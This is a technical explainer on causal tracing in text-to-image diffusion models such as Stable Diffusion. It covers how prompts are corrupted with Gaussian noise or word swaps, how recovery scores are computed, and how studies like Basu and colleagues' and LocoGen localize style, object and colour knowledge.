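# Corrupted Prompts and Baselines for Causal Tracing in Text-to-Image Models

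## How causal tracing works in a text-to-image model

Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry a particular piece of information from its input. An experimenter runs the network on an ordinary input, then on an input that lacks that information. The experimenter then replaces activations (internal values) in the second run with those from the same place in the first run, one place at a time, which researchers call patching. If patching one layer's activations restores the missing behaviour, that layer carried the information.

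The method comes from research on language models. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find the neurons and attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for stored facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the open image generator Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Most of the early experiments on images used Stable Diffusion models from 2022 to 2024, which newer generators have surpassed. Researchers still use the technique. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses attribution patching, a faster approximation of the same procedure, to identify the components behind a visual attribute.

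### From the prompt to the image

A tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word becomes one token, this prompt has eight. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a network that learned to match texts with images. CLIP's tokenizer also adds a start token before the prompt and an end-of-text token after it. The encoder expects a sequence of fixed length, so the tokenizer fills the remaining positions with padding tokens. Language models normally mask padding so that it has no influence, but according to *Padding Tone* (2025), text-to-image models can compute with padding tokens as with any others.

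Each token is then mapped to a vector in a lookup table, called its input embedding. The text encoder processes these vectors together and produces the text embedding, which also has one vector per position. An experimenter can corrupt the vectors before or after the encoder, but the two are not equivalent, because the encoder mixes information between positions. In CLIP's encoder, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the encoded vector at "house", which comes before "Van Gogh" in the prompt, contains nothing about him. The end-of-text and padding vectors come after his name and can contain information about him, so changing only the two encoded vectors at "Van Gogh" may leave some of that information in the text embedding.

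Image generation starts from an array of random Gaussian noise. In Stable Diffusion this array, the latent, is a compressed form of the picture, and a decoder turns it into pixels at the end. A denoising network receives the current latent, the step number and the text embedding, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling rule then uses the prediction to produce a slightly cleaner latent, and the process repeats over many steps. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 the denoising network is a UNet, in which Basu and colleagues count 70 layers. Each layer produces a new activation at every step, so a single "layer" in a tracing result refers to a series of activations.

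The text influences the image through attention. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL use cross-attention, in which each image position forms a query, compares it with keys computed from the text vectors, and takes in a weighted mixture of the corresponding text values. The text vectors stay fixed during denoising. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which image and text positions all supply queries, keys and values, and both sets of vectors change from layer to layer. A text position that starts out empty can therefore pick up content in later layers.

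One more ingredient affects every measurement. At each step the generator usually makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced this combination, which in rearranged form is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

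where $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding, $\varnothing$ is the input that stands for "no prompt", and $w$ is the guidance strength. For Stable Diffusion, $\varnothing$ is the CLIP encoding of the empty string, as *DiG-IN* (2023) describes. At $w=0$ the model simply follows its prompted prediction. Other authors count differently: in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) a scale of 0 means no prompt and 1 means the plain prompted prediction, so a scale of 7.5 there equals $w=6.5$ in the formula above. The prompted prediction enters with weight $1+w$. If a corruption shifts that prediction by some amount at a given latent, the combined prediction shifts by $1+w$ times as much, and guidance amplifies the accidental side effects of a corruption along with the intended ones.

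### Three runs from one starting noise

Meng and colleagues describe three runs of a language model completing "The Space Needle is in downtown". The same three runs apply to the house prompt as follows.

- In the **clean run**, the model generates an image from the original prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations.
- In the **corrupted run**, the model starts from the same noise, but the experimenter has removed or changed the information about Van Gogh. Basu and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding Gaussian noise to the input embeddings of the subject.
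- In the **restored run**, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run and overwrites the activations of one chosen layer with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If the third image looks like a Van Gogh again, the chosen layer may carry the style information. The experimenter then repeats the test on the next layer.

All three runs start from the same noise because the noise strongly affects the picture. The same prompt with two different noise arrays produces two different houses, in different places, under different skies. If the noise differed between runs, a difference in score would mix this variation with the effect of the prompt. Shared noise also matters for patching, because activations in the UNet correspond to positions in the image. Pasting the activations of a house on the left into a run that is forming a house on the right disturbs the layout, whatever information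 the layer carries. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which localizes concepts to one block of an image generator, keeps the seed (the number that fixes the random noise) and the prompt template constant within each concept. It reports that the positions of the most extreme activations depended on image content and seed, not on the attribute under study. Some samplers also draw fresh noise at every step, and the runs need to share those draws too.

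Even though the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, their latents differ after the first step. By the middle of denoising, the clean latent already contains a rough Van Gogh painting, so activations saved at that point hold information about the emerging picture as well as the text. A restoration late in the process may therefore succeed because it copies in part of the painting, which makes it weak evidence of where the words "Van Gogh" entered. This caution is inferred from how sampling works and not from a published measurement.

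### Restoring a layer, or altering one

The same comparison can run in the opposite direction. The experimenter disturbs a few layers of a clean run and checks whether the style disappears, instead of putting clean activations into a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that restoring activations tests whether they are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while disturbing them tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. The paper calls restoring "denoising" and disturbing "noising", which can be confusing in work on text-to-image models, where "denoising" already means generating the image.

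Restoring a layer in the corrupted run and disturbing it in the clean run can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the Van Gogh style appears only when layers A and B both carry it. Restoring just one of them fails because the other is still corrupted, but disturbing either one in the clean run destroys the style. If either layer is enough by itself, restoring one works, while disturbing one has no visible effect because the other still carries the style. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases AND and OR circuits, and note that an experimenter who uses only one direction will miss components. They also warn that a restored activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it. A late layer may therefore bring the style back only because it carries information that an earlier layer produced.

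For image generators, the best-known test of the second kind is LocoGen, from Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Most of the cross-attention layers receive the text embedding of the original prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while a small group of adjacent layers receives the embedding of a different prompt, "A house in the style of painting". This substitution is called injection. LocoGen tries the group at each position in the network and, for styles, selects the one where the image's similarity to the original prompt drops the most. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a group of three has 68 possible positions; the style group found there begins at layer 45.

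Injection replaces a layer's text input, and the layer then computes a new output using the current state of the picture. Restoration replaces the output itself, including whatever the clean picture contributed to it, so the two interventions are not exact opposites.

### Indirect and direct effects

The terms for these measurements come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Vig and colleagues explain it with the example of a drug that acts on an illness but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness, which makes it a mediator. The indirect effect is the part of the drug's effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the part that remains when the mediator is held fixed.

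In causal tracing, the layer plays the role of the aspirin, and the "treatment" is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The **indirect effect** of a layer is the restored score minus the corrupted score, where the restored score is measured with the prompt still corrupted and only that layer set to its clean value. The direct effect, as Vig and colleagues define it, would be measured with a clean prompt and the layer frozen at its corrupted value. Meng and colleagues found the direct effect noisy and uninformative in GPT, and used the indirect effect.

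LocoGen uses **direct effect** differently, to mean the change in the image when chosen layers of an otherwise clean run receive altered text. By Vig and colleagues' definitions, this looks like another indirect effect, measured from the clean side. The original prompt stays in place, and the mediator (the text that the chosen layers receive) takes the value it would have under the altered prompt. This comparison is also an inference from the definitions. Two papers can therefore both report a "direct effect" but measure different things.

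### The recovery score

An indirect effect needs a scale. A gain of 0.07 means little until one knows how much there was to regain, and so many studies divide by the whole distance between the clean and the corrupted run:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{restored}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $S$ is any measure of how well the output shows the information under study. For images it is often a CLIP score, the similarity between an image and a text as a CLIP model measures it. Suppose the clean image scores 0.30 against the original prompt, the corrupted image 0.20 and the restored image 0.27. Then

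$$R = \frac{0.27 - 0.20}{0.30 - 0.20} = 0.7$$

and the layer has recovered 70 per cent of the loss. These numbers are invented, but the distance between them is realistic. When Basu and colleagues removed fifty artists' styles from Stable Diffusion in 2023, the score of the images against the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises one of its metrics in this way, so that 0 is the corrupted level and 1 is full restoration. The score is negative when patching makes the output worse than the corrupted run, and exceeds 1 when the restored image matches the prompt better than the clean one did. The textbook account of patching in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same ratio for a language model's answer probabilities, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies it in both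 directions to models that answer questions about images. For an injection test, the numerator is the change when only the chosen layers receive the altered text, and the denominator is the change when every layer receives it.

The 2023 Stable Diffusion study used the restored image's CLIP score without normalising it, because the corrupted score is the same for every layer of a given caption. The restored score is enough to rank layers within one caption, but not to compare captions or two ways of corrupting the same caption, because the corrupted score is in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalised score. The following invented cases hold the clean and restored scores constant and change only the corrupted one.

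| Corrupted | Restored | Clean | Indirect effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

An experimenter who counts a layer as important when its result is above 0.6 would report this layer in the first case but not in the other two, even though the restored image has the same score in all three. Weak corruption also makes the result sensitive to noise. With a corrupted score of 0.29, the denominator is 0.01, so a chance fluctuation of 0.01 in the restored score changes the result by 1.

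In real experiments, unlike in the table, changing the corruption also changes the restored run's score, because that run contains the corruption everywhere except at the patched layer. The pattern across layers can change too. Zhang and Nanda traced facts in GPT-2 XL with two corruptions, Gaussian noise on the subject and a swap for a similar subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with the swap, and across their settings the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They do not conclude that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper pattern. These results suggest that a recovery score depends on both the layer and the corruption.

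### What a good corruption must do

The first requirement is that the corruption **removes the attribute**. If the corrupted image still looks like a Van Gogh, there is nothing to restore, and the denominator shrinks towards zero. The corruption has to cover everything that carries the attribute, including padding where it does.

The corruption should also **leave the rest of the image unchanged**, because patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from an Italian version would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, while using activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it represents the landmark. Likewise, changing Van Gogh to Monet traces where the model represents the painter, without affecting layers that only represent that the image is a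 painting.

Finally, the corruption should **keep activations within the range that ordinary prompts produce**. Outside that range, layers may stop working normally, and a restoration may then repair the damage without supplying any information about the attribute. Zhang and Nanda suspect that this explains part of the gap between their two corruptions. *Padding Tone* avoids the problem by replacing text vectors with clean pads, the encoder's output for a sequence of only padding tokens. Clean pads contain nothing from the prompt but keep the usual length and distribution.

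An experimenter cannot tell from a single CLIP score which of these requirements has failed. Suppose a corruption meant to remove only the Van Gogh style also removes the house, and the score drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Restoring some layer then brings back a plain, photographic house, and the score rises to 0.25 because the full prompt mentions a house. The recovery score is 0.5, even though none of the Van Gogh style has returned.

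## Adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embedding

An experimenter can corrupt a word by adding Gaussian noise to its embedding, without having to choose a replacement word. Meng and colleagues used this method on the language model GPT-2 XL, and Basu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion in 2023.

The recipe changes the vectors that enter the model's first layer. GPT-2 XL looks up an input embedding for each token and adds a positional vector, which marks the token's place in the sequence. For every token $i$ in the subject span, the experimenter then sets

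$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu^2 I), \qquad \nu = 3\sigma$$

where $h_i$ is the token's vector, $\epsilon$ holds an independent Gaussian random number for each component, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise falls on the landmark's name and leaves the other input vectors as they were.

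Meng and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, running each with ten different noise samples. The correct next token had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.47 per cent in the corrupted run, which they report as a loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation vector, at layer 15 of the last subject token, recovered 8.7 points on average, or 47 per cent of the loss.

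The noise has to cover the whole name, because the last token does not always carry the decisive information. In "Windows Media Player", for example, the first word mattered most for recalling the manufacturer. When Meng and colleagues extended the noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller but appeared in the same places.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses this method, adding noise of three standard deviations to the subject's embedding in models that generate text by filling in masked positions. It estimates $\sigma$ once for each model. In all four models tested, restoration was effective at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, roughly where Meng and colleagues had found it effective in GPT-2 XL.

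### How large the noise is

The factor of 3 is easier to judge by comparing the lengths of the noise and the embedding. If an embedding has $d$ components with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Noise with standard deviation $k\sigma$ has a typical length of $k\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so it is $k$ times as long as the embedding for any $d$.

The text vectors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 components. With an illustrative $\sigma$ of 0.01, the embedding has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$, and noise at $3\sigma$ has a length of about 0.83. Random noise in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so by the Pythagorean theorem, adding noise at $k\sigma$ multiplies the embedding's length by about $\sqrt{1+k^2}$. The cosine of the angle between the original and noised vectors is about $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$.

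| Noise scale | Noise length ÷ embedding length | Noised length ÷ original length | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| $1\sigma$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| $3\sigma$ | 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| $10\sigma$ | 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 |

At $1\sigma$ the noised vector still points largely in the original direction. This fits the result Meng and colleagues got at that scale, where the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became so small that they could hardly see the effect of restoring anything.

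Noise at $3\sigma$ does not strictly erase the word either. One could try to identify it by taking the dot product of the noised vector with every embedding in the vocabulary. If the embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, the product would average $768\sigma^2$ for the original word and zero for any other word, with a standard deviation of about $88\sigma^2$ for the other words. That gap is almost nine standard deviations, so the lookup would nearly always find the original word. Real embeddings of related words, such as the names of two painters, are more similar, which makes the lookup harder. This calculation is idealised and is not a published result, but it suggests that the noise mainly stops the network from using information that is still present. The drop in the output score measures how well it does so.

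The shape of the noise matters as well as its scale. Meng and colleagues tried uniform noise between $-3\sigma$ and $3\sigma$, which has a standard deviation of $1.73\sigma$. Its effects were large enough for tracing but smaller than those of Gaussian noise at $3\sigma$. They also drew noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This noise has the same total variance as independent noise at $1\sigma$, yet it damaged the output enough for tracing, probably because it concentrates on the directions in which words differ. The shift in the mean may also contribute.

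A researcher who copies a noise level from another model can easily get the scale wrong. Meng and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the size of those models' embeddings. They write the distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0;\nu)$, where many readers expect the second entry to be a variance, but their text describes $\nu$ as three standard deviations of the embeddings. Reading 0.025 as a variance would give the noise a standard deviation of 0.158, more than six times too large. The 2026 paper on masked diffusion models avoids this ambiguity by writing $\nu^2$.

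### The experiment on Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues traced four kinds of visual attribute in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They built the captions from templates and took most of the objects from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

| Attribute | Template | Combinations | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A photo of an object in a location | 24 objects × 7 locations | 168 |
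| Style | An object in the style of an artist or period | 80 objects × 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | An object with a colour | 80 objects × 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | An animal performing an action | 14 animals × 4 actions | 56 |

The printed list of 24 objects contains "tv" twice, so the number of distinct object captions may be 161. Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects, but excluded them because the model's images often had the wrong viewpoint or number of objects even in the clean run. Tracing tests whether restoring a layer brings an attribute back, so the clean image must show that attribute.

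For each caption, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words that name the attribute, such as "Van Gogh" in a style caption or "apple" in an object caption. They then restored the original state of one of the UNet's 70 layers at every denoising step and generated an image. They repeated this for each layer. In a separate experiment, they restored states in the text encoder, one layer and one token position at a time. The encoder has 12 blocks, each made of a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network (an MLP).

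To decide which layers count as causal, Basu and colleagues set a CLIP-score threshold for each attribute. They took ten prompts per attribute and asked people whether each restored image was faithful to its caption, yes or no. They kept the layers that passed for all ten prompts and averaged each layer's CLIP score over those prompts. They then used the lowest average as the attribute's threshold for the full set of captions.

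This procedure ties the automatic score to human judgement, but it applies the threshold to the restored image's score rather than to its improvement over the corrupted image. Suppose the noise was too weak for one caption and the corrupted image already scored 0.265. Every layer whose restoration left the image unchanged would then pass the threshold of 0.26. Subtracting the corrupted image's score would show that restoring these layers had no effect. Omitting this subtraction does not affect how layers rank for a single caption, but it can change which layers pass a fixed threshold.

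### What the noise experiment found

Basu and colleagues found causal layers in many parts of the UNet, with more in the up-block, the later part of the network, than in earlier parts. The causal layers differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer recovered style but not objects, colour or action. Restoring a residual block in the second down-block recovered objects, restoring a feed-forward layer in the same down-block recovered colour, and restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network recovered action.

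That last layer was an exception. Basu and colleagues found that most cross-attention layers were not causal. For example, when they restored the first cross-attention layer for object captions, the main object was still missing. This seems odd because text enters this UNet only through cross-attention.

Restoring a single cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion seldom brings an attribute back. This may be because the paper lists 16 cross-attention layers among the 70, and the other 15 still read the corrupted text. Meng and colleagues met a similar problem in GPT-2 XL, where restoring a single attention or MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored runs of ten adjacent layers instead. The Stable Diffusion result therefore does not show that the cross-attention layers are unimportant together.

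The style result also needs careful interpretation because the UNet's first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention layer, so it has not yet received any text within a given denoising step. At the first step, the clean and corrupted runs start from the same latent, so this layer's activations are identical in both. They differ from the second step onward only because the latents now differ. Any style this layer restores must therefore come from the partly formed clean image. This follows from the order of the layers and is not a finding of the paper. It suggests that the layer represents the style of the emerging image, but it does not show where the network turns the words "Van Gogh" into a style.

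Classifier-free guidance may provide another route for the same kind of transfer. In Basu and colleagues' formula for the restored run, the restored network produces both the prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it. The latter is made without a caption, so clean activations copied into it can carry only information about the picture.

The result was much more concentrated in the text encoder, where Basu and colleagues found a single causal state across all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last subject token. Restoring later layers did not bring the attribute back. They found the same state in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder. In v1.4, editing that layer's weights removed styles and objects, while editing other self-attention layers did not.

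The first self-attention layer may stand out partly because it is the earliest point at which an experimenter can undo noise added to the embedding, though the paper does not test this explanation. In "Van Gogh", the second token can attend to the first, so the clean state of "Gogh" after this layer may already encode the full name. If the experimenter restores that state, later positions, including the end-of-text token, can attend to it in all the remaining layers. If the experimenter restores "Gogh" only near the end of the encoder, those positions have already attended to the noised version many times, and the repair comes too late for them.

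In early Stable Diffusion models, the causal effect was concentrated in a single encoder state, but this result does not hold for all image generators. In the 2024 paper that introduced LocoGen, Basu and colleagues reported that causal tracing failed to localize knowledge in Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd.

### Three places for the noise

"Noise on the subject" can describe different experiments, because researchers can add the noise before or after the text encoder. CLIP's sequence has 77 positions. The house prompt fills them with a start token, eight words, an end-of-text token and 67 padding tokens.

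**Noise on the input embeddings** is added to the two vectors for "Van Gogh" before the encoder runs. The start token and the six words before the name keep their clean vectors, because CLIP positions cannot attend to later ones. The noise can affect the other 70 positions, which are the two subject tokens, the end-of-text token and the padding. This is the most thorough way to remove the name from the text embedding while leaving the earlier words intact. It also has side effects, because the end-of-text and padding vectors may contain information about the house as well as Van Gogh. In "A photo of an apple in a room", noise on "apple" also changes the encoded vectors for "in a room", so the corrupted image may lose the room too.

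The experimenter can add this noise before or after adding the positional vectors, and the result is the same. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) describes CLIP's encoder as starting from the sum of the token and positional embeddings, and the order of addition does not change a sum. The order would matter if the experimenter replaced the vector with noise instead, because replacing the sum would also remove the information about position.

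This method adds Gaussian noise to the subject span of the text embedding, the two vectors for "Van Gogh", after the encoder has finished. The other 75 vectors stay as they were in the clean run. This preserves the information about the house, but also any information about the name in the end-of-text and padding vectors. Stronger noise on the same two positions cannot remove that information.

**Noise on the whole text embedding** affects every position, so no clean text vector remains in the layers that receive it. In a supplementary test, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption embedding with Gaussian noise at every cross-attention layer after the layer they restored. They restored a residual block in the second down-block, which is one of the causal layers for objects and has at least 12 of the 16 cross-attention layers after it. In the examples they show, restoring this block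 produced images with the right objects, while restoring randomly chosen non-causal layers did not.

Basu and colleagues conclude that certain activations can make the model bypass the caption completely. The images show that the restored block carries enough information to produce the object without the caption in later layers. But its activations come from a clean run at every step, so they may also carry information about the partly generated image. The test also removes the whole caption, not just the object, so a successful restoration may also recover the setting. The evidence consists of selected images, with no scores for the full set of captions.

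The paper describes this test inconsistently, as adding noise to the entire text embedding in the main text and as replacing the embedding with noise in the appendix. Unlike replacement, adding noise leaves a trace of the original vectors, as the dot-product calculation above illustrates.

Basu and colleagues also don't make it fully clear where they add the noise in the main UNet experiment. They write that they corrupted the "word embedding" of the subject, and a diagram in the conference version of their paper puts the noise on the "token embeddings". Both terms usually mean input embeddings. The paper uses the same wording for the text-encoder experiment, where the noise must enter before or inside the encoder, because restoring an encoder layer could not repair noise added afterwards. Input embeddings are therefore the most natural reading, but the appendix contrasts noise on the whole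 text embedding with noise on "the span of the token", which could also describe vectors after the encoder.

The paper's text gives no noise scale for Stable Diffusion. A replication would have to take the scale and placement of the noise from the released code, in the DiffQuickFix repository, rather than assume the $3\sigma$ used in the GPT-2 experiments.

### Choosing the scale for an image generator

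The value of $\sigma$ has to suit the vectors to which the noise is added, because vectors before and after the encoder can differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the input embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the text embedding has a standard deviation of 1. Noise with $\sigma = 0.03$ would then be three standard deviations at the input but only 0.03 standard deviations at the output, where it would probably have no visible effect.

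Too little noise leaves the attribute in the corrupted image, while too much also damages content unrelated to the subject, such as the house. In a transformer such as GPT-2 or CLIP's text encoder, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a very large noise vector can remain in the sum and outweigh the layers' outputs. Other positions that attend to the subject's position may then lose the unrelated content.

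An experimenter can look for a suitable noise range with a pilot test on a few captions, raising the noise in steps and scoring each corrupted image against both the attribute ("Van Gogh") and the content that should survive ("a house"). The best scale is the smallest at which the attribute score stops falling while the content score stays near its clean value. If no scale does both, noise at that place is a poor corruption for that prompt. This test is a suggestion based on the requirements above, not an established protocol.

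Even at a well-chosen scale, two noise samples can produce different corrupted images. One sample may push "Van Gogh" towards another style, while the next produces a plain photograph. Meng and colleagues reduced this variation by averaging over ten samples. In an image experiment, the latent's starting noise should stay fixed while the noise on the embedding changes, so that only the corruption varies between the samples being averaged.

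Averaging over several noise samples makes the recovery score more precise. If the restored score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between samples, the average of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.006. When the clean and corrupted scores are 0.10 apart and the corrupted score is known precisely, this reduces the uncertainty in the recovery score from 0.2 to about 0.06. Each sample should use the same noise for every layer, since otherwise a layer may rank higher only because its noise was milder.

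The recovery estimate also depends on how the experimenter combines the noise samples. Suppose the clean score is 0.30. With one noise sample, the corrupted image scores 0.20 and the restored image 0.25, which gives a recovery of 0.5. With another, the corrupted image scores 0.29 and the restored image 0.31, which gives a recovery of 2. The average of the two ratios is 1.25, even though the second sample barely corrupted the image. Dividing the total gain by the total loss gives $0.07/0.11 \approx 0.64$, and this method is less sensitive to failed corruptions.

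Averaging over noise samples takes a lot of compute for image generators. The four main caption sets contain 1,344 captions, so restoring each of 70 UNet layers once per caption takes 94,080 images, each with its own series of denoising steps. Ten noise samples per caption would take 940,800 images. A researcher with limited compute may learn more from several noise samples on fewer captions than from a single sample on all of them, because comparing samples shows how much a layer's score depends on the particular noise.

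### Vectors that match no word

The main objection to Gaussian noise is that it creates inputs the model never receives in normal use. A lookup table returns one vector for each token, and a noised vector almost certainly matches none of them. At $3\sigma$ it is also about three times as long as a typical embedding. Restoring a layer may then improve the image merely by repairing the damage this input causes, as Zhang and Nanda suspected of some results in language models.

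Meng and colleagues tested different kinds of noise and found that the traces in GPT-2 XL do not depend on one exact distribution. But uniform noise and covariance-matched noise, like Gaussian noise, produce vectors that don't correspond to any word. The agreement between the traces could therefore reflect either a feature of the model or a failure that all such inputs cause.

One advantage of noise is that it needs no replacement word. Changing "Van Gogh" to "Monet" removes one style but adds another, so the result depends on how the two painters differ. Many subjects have no obvious neutral substitute, and someone would have to choose one for every caption. Noise works the same way for an artist, a colour, an animal's action or a toothbrush, which makes it practical for more than a thousand captions. It also keeps the number of tokens the same, so every position in the corrupted run lines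 up with the same position in the clean run.

A control experiment could test how far the objection applies in a particular case. The experimenter would corrupt "A house in the style of Van Gogh" with noise as before, but restore a layer with activations from a clean run of "A house in the style of Monet", generated from the same starting noise. If this raises the image's similarity to "Van Gogh" almost as much as restoring the correct activations does, most of the gain comes from repairing general damage or restoring painting-like features that the two artists share. If only the correct activations raise it, the layer carries information specific to Van Gogh. The studies described here do not report this control for Stable Diffusion.

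## Replacing or deleting the subject word

An experimenter can avoid vectors that match no word by changing the prompt itself. For example, "A house in the style of Van Gogh" becomes "A house in the style of Monet", which the text encoder processes as usual. The image generator then receives a normal text embedding in which no vector depends on the name "Van Gogh".

A drawback of replacing the subject word is that the result depends on the replacement, because restoring a layer has no effect if its activations are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. The method therefore localizes the difference between the two prompts rather than the replaced word.

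Replacing the text that a prompt asks for can also change other parts of the image. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for a photo of a young man holding a sign, with strong emotion on his face. They replaced obscene text on the sign with a milder version and kept the random seed and the rest of the prompt the same. The man's face changed along with the sign, and a facial-expression classifier detected less anger and more neutral faces. They compared only seven pairs of texts, with ten images for each prompt. Still, a trace based on such a swap could identify layers that affect the face rather than the lettering.

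Replacing an artist's name can have similar side effects. When Basu and colleagues edited several models in 2024 to remove Van Gogh's style, his brushstrokes disappeared, and in some images the patterns in the sky did too. Replacing "Van Gogh" in a prompt can likewise remove a swirling sky, whether the sky counts as style or content.

### A generic term, a rival or nothing

Replacing "Van Gogh" with **a generic term** gives "A house in the style of a painting". Both prompts ask for a painted house, so the contrast picks out what makes the image a Van Gogh and not just any painting. But the generic term isn't neutral, because the model still has to produce some style, probably one that is common in its training data. If that default already looks a little like Van Gogh, the two runs will differ less.

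Replacing one painter's name with another's, such as Monet's, keeps the prompts even more similar, because both name a painter. Comparing the two can show which layers determine whose style appears, but it will miss layers that respond to any artist's name.

**Deleting the style** leaves "A house", which may well produce a photograph. The difference from the clean run then includes the painter, his style and whether the image is a painting at all. Deleting only the name leaves "A house in the style of", an unfinished phrase that is probably rare in the training data. Either deletion also shortens the prompt, so the positions after the cut no longer line up with those of the clean run.

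The effect of a deletion depends on the words that remain. In an experiment on single neurons, Basu and colleagues compared prompts such as "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" with the same prompts without the artist's name. Both versions keep the word "painting", so this deletion works much like a generic replacement. They ranked neurons in the chosen cross-attention layers by how much their activations differed between the two sets of prompts. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style, but switching off more also lowered image quality. Basu and colleagues suggest that these neurons also hold information about other visual attributes.

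An invented example shows how much the replacement matters. Suppose the clean image has a CLIP score of 0.30 against "Van Gogh", and one layer represents only that the image is a painting. The experimenter restores that layer after each of the three corruptions.

| Corrupted prompt | Corrupted score | Restored score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A house | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| A house in the style of a painting | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
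| A house in the style of Monet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

After the deletion, restoring the layer turns a photograph into a painting. This recovers almost half the loss because a painting resembles a Van Gogh more than a photograph does, even though the layer carries nothing specific to him. An experimenter should use the deletion to find where the model represents "painting", and the generic term or the rival to find where it represents Van Gogh.

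A rival also allows a two-sided score. Let $S_V$ be the image's similarity to "Van Gogh" and $S_M$ its similarity to "Monet". The difference

$$D = S_V - S_M$$

ignores anything that raises both similarities equally, such as a more painterly surface. Suppose the clean image scores 0.30 for Van Gogh and 0.24 for Monet, and the corrupted image scores the reverse. $D$ then falls from 0.06 to −0.06. A restored image that scores 0.27 for both has $D = 0$, which is a recovery of 0.5. But a ruined image that scores 0.18 for both also has $D = 0$ and the same recovery. The experimenter therefore needs to report the two similarities as well as their difference.

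The choice of rival also affects the result. Monet's style is fairly close to Van Gogh's, while replacing Van Gogh with Picasso would probably change shapes and composition as well as colour and brushwork. Repeating the trace with several rivals is not an established procedure, but it would show which layers appear every time and which depend on one pair of painters.

An unrelated prompt differs from the original in almost every respect. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt that contains an unwanted concept with an irrelevant one to remove the concept from Stable Diffusion v1.5. It scores the importance of each activation in the feed-forward layers under both prompts, then patches only those whose score reaches a threshold under the irrelevant prompt and is higher still under the prompt with the concept. In a test on nudity, patching without this selection removed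 the concept but also damaged much else, lowering the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) from 31.38 to 25.75. With the selection, the score was 30.42.

### How LocoGen searches for layers

LocoGen, the injection method from the 2024 paper by Basu and colleagues, uses word swaps to find the cross-attention layers that control an attribute. It needs $N$ prompt pairs, each made up of an original prompt $T_i$ and the same prompt with the attribute removed or changed, $T'_i$. The text encoder turns them into the embeddings $c_i$ and $c'_i$. For a model with $M$ cross-attention layers, the search runs as follows.

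1. Choose a window size $m$, and list every group of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers. A group starts at layer $j$ and ends at layer $j+m-1$, so there are $M-m+1$ of them.
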